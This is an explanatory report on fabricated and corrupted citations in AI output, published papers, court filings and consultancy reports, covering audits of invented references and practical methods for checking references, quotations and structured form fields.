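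Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the presence of a citation is part of the problem. But "real" means only that the cited work exists. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no matching academic citations, so the researchers borrowed details from works in science, medicine and law. A true statement about a film might therefore cite a medical paper. In science and medicine too, the claims and citations came from different datasets. Many of the citations therefore did not support the claims, and a careful reader should have found them odd.

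The legal results fit this explanation. Citations did the least harm in law, where the researchers took the real citations from the same collection of court cases as the claims. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when a citation is both real and relevant.

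The wording of a citation mattered more than the prestige of its venue. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. Opening with "According to" and the source was the riskiest or second riskiest format for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six.

None of the models could look anything up, and most were small. The result shows that a reviewing model's verdict on a claim can depend on a citation it has not checked. This may not hold for a stronger model with web search, which could find out that the reference is fabricated.

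### What expert reviewers might do differently

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public judging short answers, often on subjects they knew little about. A citation could make them more likely to believe an answer, and they seldom examined the citation. An expert reviewer knows the literature, may recognize a missing or misdescribed paper, and has a duty to look for mistakes. Citations should therefore persuade expert reviewers less, but none of these experiments measured how much less.

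Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also generally presumed that citations were sound unless something made them suspicious. One described citation as "something everyone implicitly agrees on", and reviewers said they had little guidance on how to check it. Fabricated references have passed peer review and appeared in published papers, so expert reviewers do not reliably catch them.

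One reviewer said that finding a mistake would change their view of the paper. If that is common, a single fabricated reference could prompt an expert to check the rest, but only if the expert notices it. Ding and colleagues' participants, by contrast, trusted later answers about as much after seeing a random citation.

Which aids are useful may also depend on how well readers know the subject. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they already knew the solution to a problem, 80% of their judgements were right when they saw only the answer, and 62% were right when they saw arguments for and against it. The subgroups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, and the participants were not experts. The result is still a reason to test such aids with reviewers before putting them into use. A direct test would be to plant fabricated references and unsupported citations in manuscripts,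 then count how many the reviewers found with each kind of aid.

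## Invented references in published papers, courts and reports

Some published papers passed peer review while citing works that do not exist. They give a rough idea of how many invented references get past the people who are supposed to catch them. They cannot show how requiring citations affects a model, because nobody knows whether the authors used one or what they asked it to do.

### References that match nothing

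The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. These came from PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post before peer review).

Their software looked up the title of each reference in two large scholarly databases and found a match for 95.1%. GPT-4o-mini then helped remove items that were not academic works and correct titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar found some of these.

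A reference can fail to match because the journal is obscure or the title is garbled, and this happened long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the share of unmatched references up to late 2022, when it was fairly stable, as a baseline and count only the rise above it. Suppose that 0.5% of references were unmatched before language models and 0.8% are unmatched now. Of a million references now, 8,000 would be unmatched, including 5,000 ordinary failures and an excess of 3,000. The researchers cannot identify which references make up the excess, so they do not call any single unmatched reference invented.

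The table shows the estimated excess in August 2025, the last month of data. The last two columns show how much the share of affected papers grew over the study period, in percentage points.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with at least half unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
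| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This figure is much less exact than it looks, because four months are extrapolated and nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a tenth of the papers and apparently scaled up the result.

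The true number is probably higher. The software compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, even if the work can't be found, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can count as real. Some real references may be counted as invented, because the newest papers may cite new works that databases don't yet list. But such delays would mostly affect the last few months, and the steep rise began in mid-2024.

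### A few inventions in many papers

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. In most of the collections, the growth is overwhelmingly in papers where at most a tenth of the references are unmatched. Authors who take some suggestions from a model and check only a few of them would produce this pattern.

SSRN fits the conclusion less well. The share of papers there with at least half of their references unmatched grew by 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 points for the lightly affected papers. But a paper in the worse group has at least five times as large a share of unmatched references. If reference lists in the two groups are about equally long, the worse group accounts for more of SSRN's invented references.

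The papers with invented references tended to have less experienced senior authors. Before 2023, their last authors had published 27% less than those of comparable papers in PubMed Central and 73% less in SSRN. Real researchers named in invented references on arXiv tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits the finding that models remember much-cited work best. A familiar surname also makes a reference look right, which may help invented references go undetected.

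### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a rate of invented references of 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through.

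The researchers also found the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the journal versions, so editors and reviewers seldom removed an invented reference from a paper they accepted. The figure excludes preprints that no journal published, so it does not measure how many bad manuscripts journals rejected. Rates of invented references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

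### Why the Lancet count is so much smaller

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), covers a similar number of papers but reports far fewer invented references. They scanned 2.5 million biomedical papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. Two years later it was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

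The two studies' estimates differ even for the same kind of paper. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of those references were fabricated. The estimate for PubMed Central in the table above is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references they checked. Topaz and colleagues included only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. Their software compared the title in each reference with the article listed under that number, then searched four databases for any title that did not match. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number.

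The audit left out 28.5 million references without an identifier, or 23% of the total. The letter describes these as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not list. That is likely true, but most invented references would also fall into this group. If about 1.2% of the excluded references were invented, they alone would account for the whole difference in rates.

The methods also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues had to identify each fabricated reference individually, and several filters removed anything that might be a formatting error. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and found that the system was right 91% of the time when it flagged a reference as fabricated, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and the larger one as a rough estimate of the total. Retraction Watch's *One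 in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* mentions a report in *Nature* that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, which is closer to the larger estimate.

In both studies, the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, and most affected papers had only a few fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit had one or two. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. They matched its narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Some have since appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. At the time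 of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

### Checking suspicious references by hand

Xu and colleagues, whose GhostCite study also tested models on references in JSON, audited 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month searching for all of the flagged ones by hand.

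| Result of the manual search | References | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real academic work | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Website, code or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| Untraceable | 603 | 23.8% |
| Real work with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

About 70% of the flags were false alarms. An automatic count could therefore exaggerate the problem several times over unless researchers subtract a baseline or check the flags by hand.

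The last two groups, which Xu and colleagues call invalid, appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. If the rate had stayed at its average for the previous five years, 0.89%, 2025 would still have had more than half as many affected papers. One security paper from 2022 cites a conference paper that is missing from the conference's complete proceedings, so untraceable references can arise without ChatGPT.

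Ordinary software can also spread a corrupted reference. Sixteen of the audited papers cite a well-known work, AugMix, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to its probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. The button produces a tidy, machine-readable record, and authors who copy it have little reason to doubt it.

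### Whether anyone looks

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers. Of the 94 who gave usable answers, 41.5% said they copied bibliography entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools in their research, 17.3% said they cited unread papers that a model had suggested, and 41.3% said they came across invented citations often or very often.

Thirty people answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who care about the subject. People also tend to overstate their own diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% reported verifying references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who copied entries unchecked. True checking rates may well be lower than the survey suggests.

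The paper reports that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates. A questionnaire about habits cannot establish that, because it doesn't examine anyone's reference lists.

### One hundred references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI, and three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and reported 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these citations by what was wrong with them.

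Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Another four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled template text, and one had a plausible but untraceable title. Some of the mixtures are what this report calls corrupted references. One cites a real paper, *MuSR*, but omits two of its authors, adds someone else and names the wrong conference. GPTZero's figure of 100 therefore somewhat overstates the number of cited works that do not exist.

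The paper's main claim is that every citation combined several kinds of deception, and that this "explain[s] why peer review fails to detect them". Every citation showed at least two kinds largely because Ansari, the only coder, gave each one both a primary and a secondary category. An invented title that suits the field, for example, counts as a second kind of failure in a reference that is already entirely invented.

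The examples also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that nobody read the references. One lists its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another lists "Firstname Lastname and Others" with a note that the link is still to come. Neither would fool an expert who read it. This explanation agrees with the survey and with the interviewed reviewers who presumed that citations were sound. A tidy reference list may hide fabrication more by giving reviewers no reason to read it than by persuading them.

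### How much of this comes from AI

In most of these papers, the evidence that a language model invented the references is circumstantial. The rise followed the spread of chatbots. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44, or about a fifth of the variation). They found the same pattern among individual papers. But an author can use a model to polish an abstract and still compile the references by hand.

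The Lancet audit could not determine what caused the fabricated references, according to Practical Neurology. It also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. CIDRAP reports that the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills may also use language models.

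Invented references can also spread by copying. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references, word for word, in an early version of another group's preprint. Later versions of the preprint corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from its training data, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it from the preprint.

Language models are still the most likely main cause of the increase. The increase appears in separate collections with different subjects and file formats, and the Lancet audit finds it with a different method. Paper mills existed before 2023, and a change in their activity would not easily explain why arXiv papers with signs of AI writing are affected more.

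The rates in real papers are also far below those in experiments. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated, while their own estimates for real papers are all under 2%. Authors evidently get most of their references from sources other than models, or remove most of the invented ones before they submit.

### Courts and consultants

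Courts have a safeguard that peer review lacks, because the opposing side benefits from finding a false citation. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) wrote a record of the decision to continue prosecuting a child, which referred three times to a 2024 judgment called *R v J*. The child's lawyers found the references after the CPS disclosed the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). Both sides agreed in court that no such judgment exists.

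The prosecutor said that the fabricated citation was a mistake for a real 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but upheld the decision to prosecute. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, whatever their supposed source, and found that they were not.

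The judgment does not identify the source of *R v J*. Bot Mutiny cites a *Guardian* report of 3 November, in which the newspaper said it understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have asked for a citation, which would fit the finding that many consumer products supply citations by default.

Opposing lawyers do not always catch a false citation quickly. In an earlier extradition appeal, the CPS cited two non-existent cases in its written grounds, and they appeared again in a later document. Nobody noticed them when the court decided whether to hear the appeal, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The CPS's junior barrister eventually questioned them, shortly before the other side did.

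The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains a worldwide database of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. It mostly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A British barrister's separate tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. Charlotin's database leaves out false citations that no court discussed, so it cannot show the share of filings that contain one.

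The quarterly number of rulings in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better models and tools and does not consider the total large. The latest figures may still grow, because a court can take months to rule on a filing and the ruling must then be added to the database. The decline is compatible with the rise in invented references in published papers. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026, and papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so authors submitted most of its newest papers in 2025.

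There is usually no opposing side to look up the references in a consultancy report. Ansari mentions a Deloitte report whose fabricated citations led to a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars, and attributes the errors to unchecked use of a language model. No database of consultancy reports comparable to Charlotin's seems to exist, so nobody can say how unusual the Deloitte report was.

All of these counts depend on someone being able to look up a reference. An invented statement without a reference cannot be checked this way, and nobody has counted such statements in papers, court filings or reports. We therefore cannot tell from the rise in fabricated references whether citations increase invention or only make some of it visible. If the prosecutor's record had set out the same principles without naming a case, the child's lawyers could have argued about the law, but they would have had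 no citation to check.

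## How reviewers can check references and structured fields

A reviewer can check a reference in six steps, starting with the cheapest.

| Step | Can software do it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the identifier and the title separately. | Yes, but a person should confirm that a missing work does not exist. |
| 2. Compare the authors, year and venue with the record. | Yes. |
| 3. Open the source. | Often, although paywalls and sites that block bots get in the way. |
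| 4. Find the passage that should support the statement. | Yes for exact quotations. For a paraphrase, a model can suggest passages. |
| 5. Judge whether the passage supports the exact statement. | A model can give a first opinion. |
| 6. Look for important statements that have no citation. | A model can list them, but a person has to decide which ones matter. |

A reference that passes every step may still be unfaithful, meaning that the model did not actually use the source it cited. Reviewers can test this only by re-running the model with altered documents.

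### Looking up the work

Reviewers need to look up the identifier and the title separately because either can mislead. An invented reference may carry the DOI of a different paper, as a few of the NeurIPS citations did, and a real reference may have a wrong DOI or none. Rao and Callison-Burch asked models with web search for bibliography entries for real papers, and the models got only 75.5% of the DOIs right.

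Chen Zhao and colleagues, who tested models with year windows and other constraints, built a typical checker. It looks up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and searches for the title in Crossref and a second database, Semantic Scholar. It then scores each record it finds:

```
score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.20 × author overlap
      + 0.15 × year agreement   + 0.05 × venue similarity
```

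A reference counts as existing if its best score is at least 0.85, as fabricated if the score is below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. A year that is off by one earns half credit, so a reference with the right title and authors, a year off by one and a completely wrong venue scores 0.875 and counts as existing. One with the right title, year and venue but invented authors scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. "Existing" means that the database holds a very similar work, so the reviewer still has to compare the details.

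The researchers checked 100 of the software's labels by hand. Precision here is the share of each label that people confirmed.

| Software's label | Exists | Fabricated | People could not settle it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 16 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 29 | 2 | 0.88 |

The software labelled none of the 45 fabricated references in the sample as existing. It labelled 29 as fabricated and 16 as unresolved, so a reviewer who checked only the "fabricated" label would have missed more than a third of them. The low precision of the "unresolved" label is less serious than it seems, because the label mainly flags references for a person to check.

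Naser validated his checker by having another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 references with high match scores, 75 with middling scores and 75 with low scores. All the high-scoring references were real, as were 71 of the middling ones. The checker had labelled the low-scoring references hallucinated, but 8 of them were real.

The middle group matters most because Naser also counted it as hallucinated in his headline rates, and it makes up 58% of the references behind those rates. Applying his validation results to both groups suggests that about 60% of the references he counted as hallucinated point to real works. This estimate is rough because no person repeated the search.

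False alarms are also common when references come from tools that rarely invent them. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through the service Scholar Sidekick. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven referred to real works and had problems such as a missing DOI, a dropped word or a title from another version.

Before calling a reference fabricated, a reviewer should search the web for the title and check the authors' publication lists. For a journal or conference article, the best evidence is the complete table of contents for the cited volume or year, because it would list a real paper even if a database doesn't cover it.

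### Why so many flags are wrong

Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when few references are fabricated. Suppose 1% of 10,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 95 of the 100 fabricated references and 99 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of its 194 flags, or 49%, are right.

The same checker performs much better or worse depending on the share of fabricated references. The lowest share in this table is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, from their audit of 111 million references.

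| Share of references fabricated | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 26 | 100 | 20% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% |

Fabrication is common in raw chatbot answers, so a flag there deserves more weight than the same flag in a published paper. In Xu and colleagues' audit of conference papers, about 70% of the flags were false alarms.

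The organizers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, also encountered false positives when they screened submissions for 2026. Their software searched several databases and the web, but ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate". For example, the software flagged papers with non-English titles that the authors had translated. The organizers therefore rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

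### Filters that need no database

Someone using a model to find literature can discard many invented references without looking anything up, by asking the same question again. A model tends to repeat the title of a real paper it has memorized, while an invented title usually changes. Naser asked each model the same question three times and compared the titles across runs and across models.

| Where the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
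|---|---|
| One of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| At least two of three runs | 88.9% |
| Answers from only one model | 16.5% |
| Answers from two models | 87.4% |
| Answers from three or more models | 95.6% |

These filters may work less well than the table suggests. In one of Naser's tasks, every model chose papers from the same supplied list. If the table includes those answers, some of the agreement comes from the list and not from memory.

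Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that a reference is real when the models are closely related. More than half of the titles that either GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano produced appeared in both models' answers, so comparing models from different companies is a better check. An invented reference that has already spread through published papers could also pass, because several models may have learned it.

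The filters tend to keep famous works and discard real papers that only one model listed, which may be the ones a specialist most needs. They are useful for trimming a reading list, but reviewers still need to look up the references that remain.

Naser also trained a classifier to predict whether a reference is hallucinated using only its text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on models it had seen in training and an average of 0.83 on models it had not, but only 0.67 on Kimi K2.5. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the verified references and 5% of those labelled hallucinated. Many of the "hallucinated" examples were probably real works, so the classifier may partly detect garbled references. It can help reviewers decide which references to look up first, but its output is not evidence that a work does not exist.

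### Comparing the details

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest catching entries that describe the wrong paper by checking only the author, venue and year. These fields tend to be wrong together. When a model got the venue wrong, it also got the DOI wrong 98% of the time.

The shortcut catches swapped papers, a serious but rare error. Only 14 of the 1,372 entries with mistakes were clear cases of this, while 895 had just one or two wrong fields. A reviewer who wants a correct bibliography therefore has to compare every field, including the co-authors. The first author's surname was right in 90.7% of entries, but all the surnames were right in only 79.6%. Some mismatches were harmless differences in how names were written.

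It is usually easier to replace a model's entry than to correct it. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool, clibib, that takes an identifier or title and fetches the record from scholarly databases. They tested two ways of using it:

- GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the paper themselves and called the tool while writing the entry. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models spoiled 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right.
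- Software fetched the record afterwards, and the model revised its finished entry against it. Across three models, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models spoiled only 0.8% of correct fields.

Separating the search from the revision probably helps, because comparing two entries is a simple task. But the comparison between the two methods gives the second an advantage, since its software looked up each paper using the link or DOI in the benchmark's own data. In the first method, the model had to find an identifier, which is closer to what a reviewer with a doubtful reference has to do.

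The researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so the tool was partly graded against its own records, and the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The tool also cannot correct an entry if the search is for the wrong paper. In the first method, it fixed 49% of missing fields but only 18% of fabricated ones.

### Checks to run before anyone reads the answer

A developer whose system retrieves its own sources can prevent most invented references with a few lines of code. Tay describes one common design. The system labels the retrieved records R1, R2 and so on, and the model cites these labels in its draft. Code checks every label against the list of retrieved records. If a label is not on the list, the model has to rewrite the answer. Otherwise, the code adds the full references, so the model never writes an author's name or a DOI.

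This check cannot detect when the model cites R1 for a fact that came from R2, or when it misreads the paper. Errors in the database will also carry over into the reference list.

Urlhealth, the tool that Rao and colleagues gave to three models, checks web links. It looks for a copy of a missing page in the Internet Archive to distinguish a dead link from one that was probably invented. It marks a link as unknown if the site blocks the request or returns an error other than a missing page. Rao and colleagues report that only 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links failed to open, but that 1.8% were likely hallucinated. These figures must be based on different counts, so it is unclear exactly how many broken links remained.

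Between 10% and 20% of the final links were unknown. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked automated visits. Reviewers should therefore open these links by hand rather than assume they are fabricated.

### Reading the source

Many reviewers stop once they have found the cited work and seen that it is on the right topic. In the audits of research agents, many of the cited pages would pass that check without supporting the facts they were cited for, so the reviewer also has to find the passage that supports each fact.

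Suppose a model writes that night-shift nurses make 12% more medication errors than day-shift nurses, and the cited paper does contain the figure 12%. The paper may report it for a single hospital, for self-reported errors, for shifts longer than 12 hours, or for a comparison with rotating shifts. In each case, the paper supports a narrower or different claim. The reviewer should check that the claim matches the source on the number, the people studied, the comparison group, and the strength of the finding. A paper that reports a link between night shifts and errors does not show that the shifts cause them.

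If the reviewer can see only the abstract, the accurate verdict is "not checked", even if the abstract sounds right. Saving the passage with the verdict lets the next person repeat the judgement in seconds and preserves the evidence if the page later changes.

A reviewer who works from the reference list will miss uncited statements. The last step is therefore to go back to the text, mark the statements its conclusion depends on, and see which have no source.

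### How many references to check by hand

A reviewer who has time for only a few references may pick some at random. Suppose that three references in a list of 30 are fabricated and the reviewer checks five. The chance of missing all three is:

```
27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 = 0.57
```

If a reviewer checks five randomly chosen references from a list of 30 that includes three fabricated ones, the chance of finding at least one fabrication is 43%. If only one reference is fabricated, the chance falls to 17%. With three fabricated references, checking ten raises the chance to 72%, and it takes 19 checks to pass 95%.

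Finding no fabricated references in five random checks is therefore weak evidence that the whole list is sound, especially since most affected biomedical papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two. It makes more sense to run software on the whole list and have the reviewer check the flagged references and the citations behind the main claims. Without software, recent and little-cited works are the best to check first, because models fabricate those references most often.

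### Checking a form field by field

Forms need a different procedure because most of their values have no reference to look up. Reviewers should first separate how many forms fit the schema from how many of the values in those forms are correct, since many dashboards combine the two. Software can check every form against the schema, but checking the values requires comparing a sample of forms with the inputs they came from. Reviewers will probably judge more independently if they fill in the field themselves before they see the model's value.

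The schema can make this easier by requiring a verbatim passage for each value. For a customer's phone call, a field might look like this:

```json
{"sentiment": {
   "value": "negative",
   "quote": "this is the third time I've had to call about it"}}
```

Code can then search for the quotation in the transcript. It should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation mark style, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. It should reject other near matches, because a single missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Requiring a minimum quotation length also helps, since a word such as "refund" will appear in almost any complaint. For numbers and dates, the code can check that the value appears in the quotation.

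The search must cover only the input. If it also covers the instructions, the model can pass by quoting an example from the prompt. The code should save the position of each match so that a reviewer can go straight to the passage and read the sentences around it.

A quotation that doesn't match the transcript is a clear reason to reject or review the value. A person can usually tell from the transcript whether the model altered a real passage or invented one.

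### What a matching quotation does not prove

A match between a quotation and the input proves only that the words are in the input. Suppose a customer said, "My brother was furious about the refund, but I'm happy with how you've handled it." The model enters "negative" for the customer's sentiment and quotes "My brother was furious about the refund". The quotation is exact, but the value is wrong because the words describe the customer's brother. A reviewer who read the whole sentence would see the error.

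Other genuine quotations can mislead in less obvious ways:

- The speaker may be denying something, asking about it or describing what might happen.
- A later part of the call may correct the statement.
- The passage may be about an earlier order or another product.
- The customer may be mistaken, in which case the form records a false claim accurately.

A matching quotation also doesn't show that the model relied on it, since quotations can be post-rationalized just as citations can.

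Matching a quotation against the input keeps invented quotations from passing as evidence. It also saves reviewers from searching the whole input, but a person or a judging model still has to decide whether the quoted passage supports the value.

### Testing whether the model will leave a field empty

Every field whose value might be missing from the input needs an escape value, such as "unknown", and the prompt should explain when to use it. The developer then has to test whether the model does so, since even a strong model may ignore escape values, as Claude Sonnet mostly did in PhantomFill.

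The most direct test is to plant records whose fields cannot be filled. For the phone calls, some planted records could have no transcript, some a transcript that stops before the complaint, and others a full call with one fact removed. The last kind is the hardest because everything else in the record looks normal. The planted records should not include a note about what is missing unless real records do too.

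Code can score these fields without a judge, as in PhantomFill. The number of planted records limits what the result can show. If the model leaves the field empty in all 50 planted records, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The test also needs records that do contain the answer, to expose a model that always abstains. Reporting the rates of both invented answers and needless abstentions shows whether a prompt change has reduced invention or merely made the model abstain more often.

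Developers can also detect some fabrication from ordinary records. If 8% of calls have no transcript but only 1% of the forms contain the escape value, the model has filled in at least 7% of the forms without evidence. This comparison requires no extra model runs, but it can't detect fabrication in forms for calls that have transcripts.

### Giving a model judge something to check

A model given a statement and its citation, but not the source, cannot verify that the source supports the statement. It can only check the statement against what it learned in training, and the citation may bias its answer, as happened in AuthorityBench.

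The judge should receive the text of the source, or at least the relevant passage with enough context to understand it. Hiding the authors and journal removes details that could influence the verdict but don't affect whether the text supports the statement. The judge should also quote the words it relied on, so that code can confirm they are in the source. It needs its own escape value, such as "unclear", for passages that don't settle the question.

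Planted errors can test the judge too. A reviewer might take 100 supported statements and change a number, a date or the group of people in half of them. The share of altered statements the judge accepts shows how often it would miss such errors. Pairing statements with sources on unrelated subjects is an easier test and would make the judge look better than it is.

### What arXiv and the conferences do

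In May 2026 arXiv set a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Hallucinated references and comments that a model left in the text are examples of such evidence, but a wrong page number probably would not be enough.

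According to Tay, authors who have served the ban must have any further paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which authors can ask for reinstatement and only some have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. Co-authors normally share responsibility unless someone added them without their consent. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

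The leading AI conferences reject papers over invented references:

- ACL, a conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the references and experts confirmed that the works did not exist. The organizers later decided that the authors must go through the normal resubmission process.
- ICLR rejected every 2026 submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for rule violations of all kinds, but did not say how many involved references. Its rules also cover peer reviewers. In its response to AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR warned that those who post very poor reviews, including ones with hallucinated references, could have their own submissions rejected. For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a statement on the use of AI.
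- NeurIPS treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top ai conference*. The handbook from NeurIPS (2026) lists penalties for breaches of its code of ethics in general, which include revoking a publication and informing the authors' institutions.

Screening companies stand to benefit from these rules. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero, which publicized the invented references in NeurIPS papers, says ICLR has hired it to check submissions.

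The ACL case is the clearest evidence that checking catches fabricated references. Reviewers had already found many in other submissions, but more than 100 papers passed peer review and failed only when software and experts did a final check. This supports checking the whole reference list after acceptance, when organizers have fewer papers to examine and authors may have added new references.

No one knows whether the penalties deter authors. The audit of 111 million references ends in August 2025, nine months before arXiv announced its ban, so it cannot show the ban's effect. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

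The workload partly supports that doubt. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but Dietterich said that its tests of moderation with language models were far from deployment. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools take work to test and install, and soon go out of date as models and users adapt.

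A fair test of the ban would compare the share of invented references on arXiv before and after May 2026 with the trend on a preprint server that did not change its rules. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether a decline came from the ban or from better models.

The penalties could also change which errors authors make. An author who runs a reference checker before submitting can replace each invented work with a real paper on the same topic. The list would then pass a screen for nonexistent works and be counted as an improvement, but if the author hasn't read the new papers, they may not support the claims they are cited for.
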